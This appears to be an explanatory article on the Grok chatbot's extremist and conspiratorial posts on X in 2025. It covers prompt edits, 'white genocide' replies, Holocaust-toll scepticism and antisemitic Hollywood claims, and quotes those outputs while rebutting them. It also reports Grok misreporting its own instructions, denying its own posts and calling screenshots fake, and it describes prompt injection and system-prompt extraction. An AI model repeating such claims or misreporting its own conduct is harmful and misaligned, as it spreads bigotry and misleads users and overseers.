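# Grok's extremist and conspiratorial posts of 2025

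## How the Grok account on X produces a reply, and what xAI wanted from it

Grok is the name of both a chatbot and the series of language models, or trained networks, that produce its text. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, released the first version in November 2023. Musk also controls X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Since March 2025, X users have been able to question Grok in public by tagging its account.

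Most of the trouble in 2025 came from the Grok account on X. In May it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that somebody is deliberately exterminating white people, in this case farmers, in conversations about other things. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Within days users found that a new version, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI's explanations concern specific parts of the system, such as a line of instructions or a software update, so judging them takes some knowledge of how the account produces a reply.

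### Three ways to reach one model

The Grok account on X is a reply bot. When a user types @grok in a post, the answer appears publicly underneath. Conversations in the Grok app and on grok.com are private. Companies can also pay for a developer interface that lets their own programs send text to the model and get text back, usually with instructions the customer has written. xAI (2025) treated these services separately in its consumer FAQ of 12 May, which covered the app and the website and referred business customers to a different document and users of Grok on X to X's help pages. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, xAI keeps the instructions for its chat assistant and reply bot in one collection and its developer tools in others.

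In the spring of 2025, Grok 3 was the model behind all three. xAI released it in February and gave developers access in April. The heise online article *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported the arrival of public tagging on 7 March.

Grok can perform differently on X than through the developer interface. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. The reply bot agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok reached through the developer interface did better than the bot, and about as well as the humans. The instructions, the search results and perhaps the exact model all differ between the two, so the comparison cannot show which caused the gap. The bot's shortfall may also be slight. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026)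 cites newer figures from the same team, based on 188 posts, of 57.9% for the bot and 59.3% for the humans. Still, a test of Grok through the developer interface is weak evidence about what the account on X will post.

### What people ask the account

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tracked the reply bot from August to November 2025. The bot posted about 13,000 replies an hour on average and answered only 62% of the posts that tagged it. About half of those posts were in English.

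A good part of this traffic is fact-checking, although that was not Grok's main purpose, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* found that "Is this true" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months, with 447,083 posts. Estimates of the share vary. Renault and colleagues collected 1,671,841 fact-checking requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, and put them at 7.6% of all interactions with the two. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found 17.8% in a random sample of 169,137 prompts from March to May 2025, and Mei and colleagues found 21.7% in 41,735 interactions. The estimates differ partly because Bobek's team gave every prompt a single label, while Mei's team allowed several, so a request could count as both a search for information and a check. Both teams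 also used other language models to label the prompts, and the models' agreement with human coders was decent but far from perfect.

Politics makes up a large share of what people ask Grok on X. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads between March and October 2025 and found that people often asked the bot to settle arguments. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok narrowly favored Peter Obi. Mei and colleagues saw users ask, months after the May episode, whether there was a "white genocide" in South Africa.

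Most of Grok's replies get few views. In the autumn sample of Mei and colleagues, the median reply had 20 views after 48 hours, while the post that opened the thread had a median of 39,304. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views and no likes in the spring. Migliarini and colleagues report a mean of 38.8 likes per reply, compared with 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' data, probably because the Migliarini collection contains more busy threads. Even in that collection, human replies in the same conversations drew more likes and many more responses than Grok's.

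So a single bad reply does little harm unless people copy it and pass it on. But at the autumn rate, a fault that affected one reply in a thousand would put about 300 bad posts on X every day, many of them in front of someone who had asked a sincere question. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. When Grok and Community Notes, X's volunteer correction scheme, both address a post, Grok usually does so first. Bobek and colleagues looked only at posts that users had asked Grok about. Among those that eventually carried a Community Note, the first question to Grok came before the note was visible in 85.7% of cases.

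### From a tag to a published post

Suppose someone on X claims that a city has abolished cash, people argue about it, and a reader adds "@grok is this true?" The reader already has a good deal of influence over the reply, having chosen the thread, the moment and the wording. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News noticed in *You know nothing, Grok* that the bot nearly always copies the tone and language of the person asking. Migliarini and colleagues found that users could get past its safety training just by setting a tone or giving it a role.

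Software then gathers what the model will read, which engineers call the context. This includes the question, the thread above it and search results. Four out of five prompts in the sample of Bobek and colleagues were replies inside an existing conversation, so most answers start from text that other people wrote, often hours earlier and without Grok in mind. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) presented live access to posts on X as the product's great advantage over its rivals. This access is also a vulnerability, because anyone whose post or web page turns up in a search can put text in front of the model. Deliberately planting text in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction is an attempted prompt injection. xAI's staff knew that retrieved text can influence an answer. In the instructions for the reply bot, which the company published in May 2025, they told the model to treat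 search results as a first pass and not as its own beliefs.

Those instructions are the system prompt, text that xAI places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Only the company's staff can change it. According to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, the staff described Grok in the reply bot's version as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The app has its own prompt. The user phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]* posted what appears to be the April version, which lets Grok 3 search the web and X, examine a user's profile and recall earlier conversations.

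Next, the model writes the answer one fragment at a time, basing each fragment on everything in the context and on what it has written so far. It receives the system prompt, other users' posts and the reader's question as one long text, with markers to show which part came from whom. Training has taught the model to give the system prompt more weight, but nothing in the software enforces this, so a hostile thread can sometimes override the instructions. The choice of fragments is also usually partly random, so the same question under the same post may get a different answer an hour later, which makes a notorious reply hard to reproduce.

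The answer then appears under Grok's name. Bobek and colleagues measured a median of 2.68 minutes from request to reply in the spring of 2025. Grok posts thousands of replies an hour, too many for employees to read first, so any check at this point has to be automatic. Once a reply is public, it can become material for later ones, because the software will collect it from the thread if someone asks a follow-up question, and a later search may find it.

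The account's posts about its own workings deserve no more trust than its other posts, because the same process produces them. On the day public tagging began, heise online asked the account about limits. It answered that there was no cap on the number of replies to a post, but it did not respond when the journalists asked for another reply.

### Changing the instructions and changing the model

xAI's staff can alter Grok's behaviour in two main ways, and the two run at very different speeds. The model reads the system prompt afresh for every reply and keeps no trace of the previous version. An employee who edits a sentence in it therefore changes the next answer as soon as the servers load the new text, which is a matter of minutes. Taking the sentence out again is just as quick.

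404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes characters on the Grok website, including a romantic anime companion, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal runs the world. xAI could create characters this different by writing a new prompt for each, without training a new model.

Training changes the network's billions of numbers, which determine which fragment of text comes next. The first round, which teaches the model to continue enormous amounts of text, is slow. xAI wrote in 2023 about keeping tens of thousands of processors synchronized for months, and it spent four months developing its first large model, Grok-1. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller scale, typically with answers that people have written or rated. BusinessGhana's *X begins rolling out Grok its rebellious chatbot to subscribers*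 lists web pages and feedback from human assistants among Grok-1's training sources. Fine-tuning takes less time than the first round, but somebody still has to assemble the examples, run the training and check what else has changed. The results stay in the model whatever the current prompt is, and they affect every product that uses the new version.

Changing the prompt is faster than replacing the model, but it is riskier if the change isn't tested. xAI says it puts a new model through numerous evaluations before connecting it to the account on X, a statement users discussed in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*. Those evaluations cannot cover a sentence that someone adds to the model's instructions the following month. Unless the company tests the new prompt with the model, users will be the first to see its effect.

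### The character xAI announced

In April 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that ChatGPT's makers were training it to be politically correct, and that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth as far as it could and try to understand the universe. Grok appeared seven months later. Its name is a verb from a Robert Heinlein novel and means to understand something deeply. xAI modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel, and gave it "a rebellious streak". The company promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems would turn down, and advised people who hated humour not to use it.

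In a more sober passage of the same announcement, xAI said it wanted its tools to be useful to people of all backgrounds and political views. Musk put less emphasis on this when he promoted Grok. TechCrunch reported at the time that he called it "based", internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology. The press picked up on the politics, as in Gizmodo's headline *Enter ‘Grok,’ Elon Musk’s Anti-Woke Chatbot*. "Woke" is the critics' word for progressive views on matters such as race and gender.

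A company can describe its model as both a neutral seeker of truth and an irreverent rebel against the left, and few readers will object. But the model has to give one answer at a time, and eventually the two descriptions will call for different answers. If the evidence on some question favours what progressives believe, a truthful answer will disappoint users who wanted a rebel.

In December 2023 Grok opened to subscribers of X's most expensive plan, and some were annoyed by its progressive answers on social justice, climate change and transgender identities. The researcher David Rozado gave it the Political Compass test, a questionnaire that places people on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Grok scored as left-libertarian, slightly further from the center than ChatGPT. Musk replied that xAI would take immediate action to move Grok closer to political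 neutrality.

The test is crude because it forces a choice on statements that a chatbot would normally discuss at length, and modest changes of wording can shift a model's score. But its result matched what subscribers were seeing. The likely reason is that xAI could ask for a playful, rebellious manner in a prompt without specifying what to rebel against, while Grok's opinions on climate or gender came largely from its training text and the people who rated its answers.

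When Musk promised to make Grok neutral, he did not say what neutral would mean, who at xAI would decide when Grok had achieved it, or whether the company would retrain the model or write it new instructions. He gave some idea of what he liked when Grok 3 arrived in early 2025. Columbia Journalism Review describes a screenshot he posted, in which the new model called the technology publication The Information "garbage", like most of the older media, and praised X as the place for raw, unfiltered news. The answer is worthless as a judgement on journalism, and the question and instructions that produced it are unknown, but Musk chose to show it to the public.

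## February to May 2025: employees' instructions and the "white genocide" replies

A few days after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." A user who asked about misinformation would therefore get an answer based on the remaining search results, with no sign that others had been left out. The restriction was also unreliable. According to VentureBeat, Walls soon got Grok to address both men in a short, profane speech about the wild things they post.

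Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company because they thought it would help. Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk was not involved. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had removed the line by 23 February.

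Even if all of this is true, it is hardly reassuring that one person could rewrite the instructions of a product in public use, on a subject that affected the owner's reputation, without needing anyone else's approval. The employee's previous job doesn't change that. To xAI's credit, it let users read the prompt, which is how they caught the line.

Removing the instruction may not have restored Grok's old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or another hidden control. When someone asked xAI to disclose such controls as well, Babuschkin answered "Good point". The tests are weak evidence because Grok's answers vary and its search results change from week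 to week. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that Grok had recently called Musk the likely "biggest disinformation spreader on X", so any softening was incomplete.

### 14 May

xAI said that someone made the next unapproved change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Few people seem to have noticed for some hours. A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW put the first complaints in the afternoon, and The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the pattern first.

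A baseball podcast asked Grok about the statistics of the Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* quotes the answer, which gave a number for Henderson's season and then immediately discussed farm murders in South Africa and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. Another user posted a photograph of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reports that Grok couldn't identify the place but wrote that farm attacks in South Africa were "real and brutal". A third user asked Grok to explain a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok advised readers to drop their weapons and build a base together, then brought up South Africa.

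When users told Grok that it had gone off topic, it apologised and then returned to white genocide. It also kept to the style users had asked for, and in one reply explained the subject in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

The fault did not affect every reply. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* describes a small test that afternoon. The reporter asked "is this true?" under a comedy writer's year-old photograph of his puppy and got a paragraph on farm murders. When the reporter asked the same question under a famous joke about spending $3,600 on candles, Grok sensibly explained the joke. It also responded normally to a question about a Time magazine article. That day, a user who had asked Grok about white genocide in March asked whether anything had changed, and Grok replied that no credible evidence supported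 the claim.

Most reports say the episode lasted a few hours, measured from the first complaints to the return of normal answers. The instruction was probably in place for much of the day, if it was added at 3:15 a.m. as xAI said. Axios also mentioned screenshots of similar replies from the preceding days, which would not fit xAI's timing, but it could not verify them.

By 6:45 that evening in New York, the reply to Gizmodo's puppy question had disappeared, along with many others. It isn't clear who removed them. Gizmodo thought X had, while AFP wrote that Grok had begun deleting replies. When a user asked Grok, it guessed that X's moderation policies were responsible. The deletions limited how many people saw the posts, but they left researchers with only screenshots and no count of the replies the instruction had affected.

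### The claim about South African farmers

Soer (2025), in *The Far-Right Fantasy of White Genocide*, describes the idea of a white genocide as a longstanding far-right fantasy. Trump put the idea to South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, in the White House later in May 2025. In the general version, neo-Nazis and white supremacists claim that non-white people are exterminating whites around the world, often with Jews as the supposed organisers. Proponents of the South African version cite murders on farms and "Kill the Boer". In many of its replies, Grok cited high murder figures from AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners, the white minority that dominated South African politics under apartheid. AfriForum has objected to how Soer's article represents it.

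Attackers rob and kill South African farmers, sometimes with great brutality. This would be genocide only if the attackers were trying to destroy white people as a group, so the relevant evidence is who the victims are and why the attackers chose them. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) cites South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the motive is nearly always theft. It also cites a 2018 analysis in which the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that monitors extremism, found that white South Africans, about 9% of the population, were underrepresented among murder victims. In February 2025 a South African court found that claims of a white genocide were untrue.

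The day before the fault, Grok had said in a reply that there were 806 farm murders between 2010 and August 2023, about 59 a year, and more than 19,000 murders in the whole country in 2019. These numbers come from a chatbot and need checking, but even the count of over 4,000 farm murders since 1994 that Grok attributed to AfriForum in the puppy reply works out at roughly 130 a year. Because there are few farmers, each could still face a high risk even if farm murders are a small share of the total. A high risk of robbery and murder on isolated farms is a serious problem for the police, but it is not evidence of a plan to exterminate a race.

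Claims of white genocide in South Africa were in the news that week. On Monday 12 May the first group of Afrikaners given refugee status by the Trump administration landed near Washington, and Trump spoke of a "genocide that's taking place". Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused its leaders of openly pushing for the genocide of white people. On 24 March he wrote that the legacy media never mentioned white genocide there because it didn't fit their narrative. When a user asked Grok to check this, it answered that no trustworthy sources supported his claim.

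Grok contradicted Musk again just before the fault. Musk had shared a video of a road lined with white crosses, adding "So many crosses". The account that posted the video claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer, and users tagged Grok to check. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that Grok corrected the claim, replying that the crosses belong to a monument for victims of any race. Musk's post had reached 43 million views by the following day, and the request for a fact-check was the top reply.

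### Why an instruction on one topic surfaced everywhere

The system prompt comes before every question, so a sentence in it about South Africa is part of the context even when someone asks about baseball. Companies put plenty of specialised guidance in prompts, usually with a condition such as "if the user asks about elections", and models learn in training to ignore guidance that doesn't apply. Without the condition, a model may treat the sentence as a task to carry out in every reply.

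Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist who questioned Grok that day, got it to produce a purportedly verbatim copy of the instruction. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* prints the text. It begins "When responding to queries" and requires the model to accept the white genocide narrative as real, "even if the query is unrelated". It also calls for more primary data and for scepticism towards mainstream accounts that dismiss the claim. Tufekci concluded that somebody had meant the instruction to cover only questions about racial violence in South Africa, but had worded the first four words so badly that it applied to every question. That would explain the baseball replies, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase about unrelated queries. If the text is genuine, its author seems to have meant it to apply to them.

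The landscape reply is better evidence for a prompt than Grok's alleged quotation of it. Grok wrote that the picture was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate", though nobody in the conversation had mentioned farm attacks. A model would have little reason to rule out that connection unless the subject had already come up elsewhere in its context.

The replies also resembled one another closely. Newsday reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got one under a photograph she had taken at a dog show. In Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial*, she points out that a chatbot's answers normally vary, whereas these kept making nearly identical points, and concludes that someone had "hard-coded" them. The wording changed from reply to reply, which doesn't fit a fixed text pasted in by the software,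 if that is what she meant. An instruction listing what to mention would produce the same points in different words.

Foulds, Feldman and Pan, in *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, report that independent researchers later got similar replies by putting two sentences in front of ordinary questions. The added text told the model always to regard claims of "white genocide" as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". The experiment shows that two sentences are enough to produce such replies, but it can't show that xAI's servers held those sentences or anything very like them.

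The instruction changed Grok's topic more than its opinion. Most of the surviving replies do not say that a genocide is under way. In the Henderson reply, Grok found no conclusive evidence, and in the one about the puppy it was "skeptical of both sides". In the landscape reply it leaned further toward the claim, calling distrust of mainstream denials "warranted". Grok had learned from a great deal of text in which courts and journalists reject the claim, so the hedging could be a compromise between that training and an order to accept the claim. The instruction may also have asked for hedging, as Tufekci's version does. Either way, the puppy reply gave the user the impression that a debunked theory was an open question.

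Before xAI gave its explanation, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested two possible causes to 404 Media. One was that a round of fine-tuning might have gone wrong. A model trained too hard on a few examples can overfit, applying the new pattern where it doesn't belong. The other was deliberate steering inside the network, as Anthropic had done in 2024 with a demonstration version of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's researchers amplified the internal activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, after which Claude brought the bridge into nearly everything. Riedl said that nobody would do such steering by accident.

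Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought neither method fit what had happened. He argued that a careful change to the network would show up mainly in answers to relevant questions, and would take far longer to make than this one apparently had. His point about time is stronger than his point about relevance, because overfitting and the bridge experiment both produce irrelevant answers. The abrupt end of the replies is weaker evidence against a change to the network, since a company can go back to an earlier version of a model almost as fast as it can edit a prompt.

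Data poisoning, in which someone plants false or slanted material in a model's training data, is even less likely. It would have had to take effect on one Wednesday, without a new model, and stop by Thursday. Planted posts could have reached Grok faster through its search results. But a search prompted by a post about a puppy or a baseball player would not normally return material about South African farms, so an attacker would have had to plant posts across much of X.

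No one has explained why some replies stayed normal. Chance or the content of the thread may have played a part, or the new text may not have reached every server. Gizmodo guessed that many people had asked about the candle joke before and that this somehow kept the answer normal.

### Grok's accounts of its own instructions

On Wednesday Grok replied to a number of users that it "appears I was instructed to address the topic" of white genocide. CNBC saw such replies and reproduced them from several accounts. By Thursday morning its replies denied that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject.

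Grok then gave Nolan and Smith, reporting for Fortune, a long apology. It wrote that its creators at xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the narrative as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated, and that this "conflicted with my core design". The Present Age quotes a later answer in which Grok retracted this account and said there had been no directive, only a glitch caused by "an over-weighted subset of training data".

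The answers contradict each other because the model has no record of its past and can only continue the text in front of it. If that text includes an instruction, the model can copy it out, sometimes word for word. Users obtain system prompts this way, and the results can be real, as Babuschkin confirmed for the February line. But a model can also make up an instruction and state it just as confidently, especially if the question suggests that there was one, as CNBC's did when it asked, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?"

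Once xAI had restored the old prompt, the instruction was no longer there for Grok to copy. The apology to Fortune describes the fault as already fixed. If it was, the instruction was not in the prompt when the model wrote the apology, and the model probably based its account on the question and on posts and articles found by search. The later denial included a link to a Business Insider article on the affair.

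Grok's remark about a conflict with its "core design" is the least reliable, because a model cannot look up how its developers trained it or what they intended. Its description of that design as evidence-based, sceptical and truth-seeking matches what xAI says about Grok in public.

The replies from Wednesday are stronger evidence because they came while the fault was active and CNBC got the same result from more than one account. They were a reasonable lead, and xAI later confirmed the outline. It has not confirmed Tufekci's text. The text matches the replies well, including their distrust of the mainstream, but a model asked to explain a run of such replies could have produced an instruction to fit them.

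### What xAI said and what it left out

xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday 15 May. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated the company's internal policies and "core values". It also said that it had investigated thoroughly, and that whoever made the change had bypassed its code review process.

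xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read and comment on them, and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also promised that a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock to catch problems that automated systems missed. xAI began publishing prompts that week, but in July the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the published history was missing wording the company blamed for the next scandal.

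xAI's central claim, that a change to the prompt caused the replies, agrees with everything outsiders had found. The rest is hard to check because xAI did not name the person who made the change, give a motive or publish the wording. It referred only to "a political topic", without mentioning South Africa or white genocide. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. Companies that review code normally record who changed what, so after a thorough investigation xAI presumably knew who was responsible.

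In its announcement, xAI promised to stop employees from doing this again, which implies that an employee was responsible. Foulds and colleagues write that the company blamed a rogue employee, but the words "rogue employee" are not in the announcement. They come from one of Grok's replies, which attributed them to xAI.

Many people suspected Musk. He had a motive, because Grok had just corrected him in front of a very large audience, and he has a history of intervening. Platformer reported in 2023 that he had X's ranking system changed after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than his own. Musk was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, where it was early afternoon, so jokes about him being awake at 3:15 a.m. were mistaken. Gizmodo reviewed all this and conceded that it had no proof. Employees who had watched Grok embarrass their boss might have wanted to help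 him without being asked, which is roughly what Babuschkin said had happened in February. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

The culprit's identity matters less for judging xAI's controls. After February, the company knew that a single person could slip a political instruction into Grok's prompt. Less than three months later somebody did it again, this time getting around a review process. xAI did not say whether that process already existed in February. Apparently nobody tested the new text on a few ordinary questions either, which would have exposed the fault in minutes. Paul Graham, cofounder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said the replies looked like the bugs that follow a recent patch. He hoped they weren't, because it would be very bad if the people who control widely used AIs edited the AIs' opinions on the fly.

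DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, recalls Musk's response to a competitor's error in February 2024. Google's image generator Gemini had produced images of Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers, apparently because Google had instructed it to vary the people it showed. Musk called this "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Google paused the feature, and the executive in charge explained the error and apologised. When DiResta wrote, two days after the Grok episode, Musk was posting about South African politics and a video game but had not directly acknowledged Grok's replies.

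### The Holocaust death toll

On Thursday 15 May, a day after the South Africa replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of around six million to "mainstream sources" and said it was sceptical "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The same reply condemned the genocide without reservation. Rolling Stone was the first to report it. Primary evidence for the death toll is abundant, and much of it comes from the Nazis' own records. The US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims.

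Grok again gave several explanations for its answer about the Holocaust death toll. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* reports that a reply on Friday blamed the unauthorized change of 14 May for making Grok question mainstream narratives. Futurism quotes two more replies. One called the answer "nuanced, not skeptical". The other attributed it to a "programming error" and said Grok's remark about academic debate over exact figures was true but misinterpreted. xAI itself had not said whether the two incidents were connected.

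The Holocaust reply may have been connected to the South Africa instruction. The Decoder pointed out that an order to be sceptical of mainstream narratives about South Africa could also affect Grok's answers on other subjects, and the instruction that Tufekci obtained contains such an order, as well as a call for primary data. But CNBC found that Grok's answers about its programming had already changed by Thursday morning, and Grok gave 15 May as the date of the correction. If the Holocaust reply came after xAI had restored the prompt, the modification cannot have caused it directly.

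The ordinary prompt, with its warning against blind deference to the mainstream, would then be a possible cause. A model that follows this warning too literally could doubt a well-documented number because mainstream sources report it. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would need to know exactly when Grok replied and when xAI restored the old text, and would then have to ask the same question many times under each prompt.

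On Sunday 18 May, Grok was giving the six million figure and calling it widely corroborated by historians. In July, American legislators asked xAI whether it had followed a different testing process for the update of 14 May, after which, they wrote, Grok "engaged in Holocaust denial" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

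## June to 8 July 2025: a rightward revision and the antisemitic posts

xAI had disowned the May instruction as unauthorised. Musk called for the next revision himself, in public, after Grok answered a question in mid-June about political violence in the United States. Grok said that recent violence from the right had been more common than violence from the left, and that it tended to be more deadly. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political* notes that several studies support the second point. A user complained that Grok was too progressive, and Musk joined in, accusing it of "parroting legacy media" and promising to fix it.

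Musk then said that an upcoming version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors. On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on. He clarified that he meant things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to Good Morning America.

Many of the replies met only the first condition. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that users had submitted claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) also reports Holocaust denial among the replies. It isn't known whether xAI trained Grok on any of them. But asking the public for offensive truths is a poor way to collect truths, because it is easier to tell whether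 a statement is offensive than whether it is true.

Earlier the same day, someone had asked Grok what the next version would change. It replied that xAI would probably cut back material that people saw as overly progressive, to fit "'truth' as Elon sees it". The model had no inside knowledge of the company's plans, but Musk's posts made this an easy guess.

### The Fourth of July changes

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference when they asked it questions. The post drew nearly 50 million views. Musk did not say in the post whether xAI had retrained the model, rewritten its instructions or done both. The bot was still running on Grok 3, since Grok 4 was not due until the following Wednesday.

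The first change that outsiders could read came two days later. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, an article from The Verge, reports that xAI added lines to the published system prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. xAI instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides when answering questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" without telling the user about this assumption. It also instructed Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

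Together, the two instructions told the model to distrust one group of sources and to be more willing to offend, and left it a few seconds to determine which claims were well substantiated. An editor could defend either instruction on its own, since the first, read strictly, covers opinions in the media and not factual reporting, and the second requires evidence.

The May prompt had already told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers to the public, considered the new version more aggressive. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Hansen dated the change to Monday. The Verge gives a more exact time, but Hansen may have meant a different edit, because eWeek counted several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

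The published text is also an imperfect guide to Grok's instructions at the time. xAI could have deployed the lines before posting them on GitHub, and The Verge pointed out that the company might have made other changes without publishing them.

### Hollywood, the floods and a reply in Musk's voice

Grok's best-known answers from that weekend are about the film industry. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Upgraded AI Is Spewing Antisemitic Propaganda* (2025) reproduces the exchange. One user wrote that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know". Another tagged Grok and asked, "once I know what?" Grok answered "pervasive ideological biases, propaganda, and subversive tropes in Hollywood", giving anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity as examples. Asked whether this was true, it said that extensive critiques substantiated it.

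A user then asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and was injecting these themes. Grok answered yes, writing that Jewish executives had founded the major studios and still dominated their leadership, and that critics linked this to progressive and "subversive" content. In a further reply, it suggested that Jewish studio heads might have promoted such themes either to assimilate into secular American life or to deliberately undermine the culture.

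Jewish immigrants founded several of the big studios, which partly explains why the conspiracy theory has lasted. The theory is antisemitic because it treats the executives' religion as the explanation for what appears on screen and suggests a coordinated plan. Grok had rejected this reasoning a few weeks earlier. eWeek quotes a June reply in which it said that many factors shape media content, "not just leaders' religion", and called claims of Jewish control antisemitic.

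The users pushed Grok hard in this exchange, with an unfinished sentence that invited it to supply a secret and a leading question about "a particular group". Still, Grok was the first to mention race, politics or Jews. It was still defending itself on Monday 7 July. MobileSyrup (2025) quotes a post in which Grok said its response had "sparked heated debate" and claimed that Hollywood's patterns were well documented, citing recent *Star Wars* productions and the horror film *Get Out*.

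The date of the Hollywood exchange matters because xAI later blamed the July scandal on an update that it dated to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. Axios and Fast Company (2025) date the first Hollywood answers to Saturday 5 July. The posts in Gizmodo's article are dated Sunday 6 July, and The Forward, a Jewish American newspaper, also gives Sunday. The difference may be due to time zones, since late Saturday evening in America is Sunday in Europe. On either date, Grok was giving these answers at least a day before the update. The Verge also places them before xAI published the new prompt lines, although those lines may already have been live.

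Grok also criticized Trump that weekend. Floods in central Texas had by then killed dozens of people, including girls at Camp Mystic, a Christian summer camp, and the toll later passed 100. On Saturday Grok told several users that Trump's cuts to the weather services, pushed by Musk's government cost-cutting team, had delayed warnings and contributed to the deaths. "Facts over feelings," it added. Users objected that Trump had only just signed the budget in question and that it would not take effect until 2026. Gizmodo found no credible reports linking the cuts to the deaths. Both conservatives and progressives posted screenshots that weekend of answers that annoyed them.

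Quiroz-Gutierrez's example of the opposite complaint was an answer much closer to what Musk had asked for. Grok told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommended the reforms in Project 2025, a foundation-led plan for a Republican administration.

When a user asked whether there was evidence of contact between Musk and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk recalling a short visit. It apologised for the slip. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that the reply disappeared almost a day later and that Grok then told users the screenshots were fake. According to Gizmodo, it apologised again when users produced more proof. As in May, Grok had no memory of its own posts, and it could find less evidence of this one after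 the original was gone.

### The "Cindy Steinberg" replies

xAI noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of Tuesday 8 July and began to investigate, according to the company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. News reports rarely give the time of a particular post that day, but the replies can be put in rough order by what they answer.

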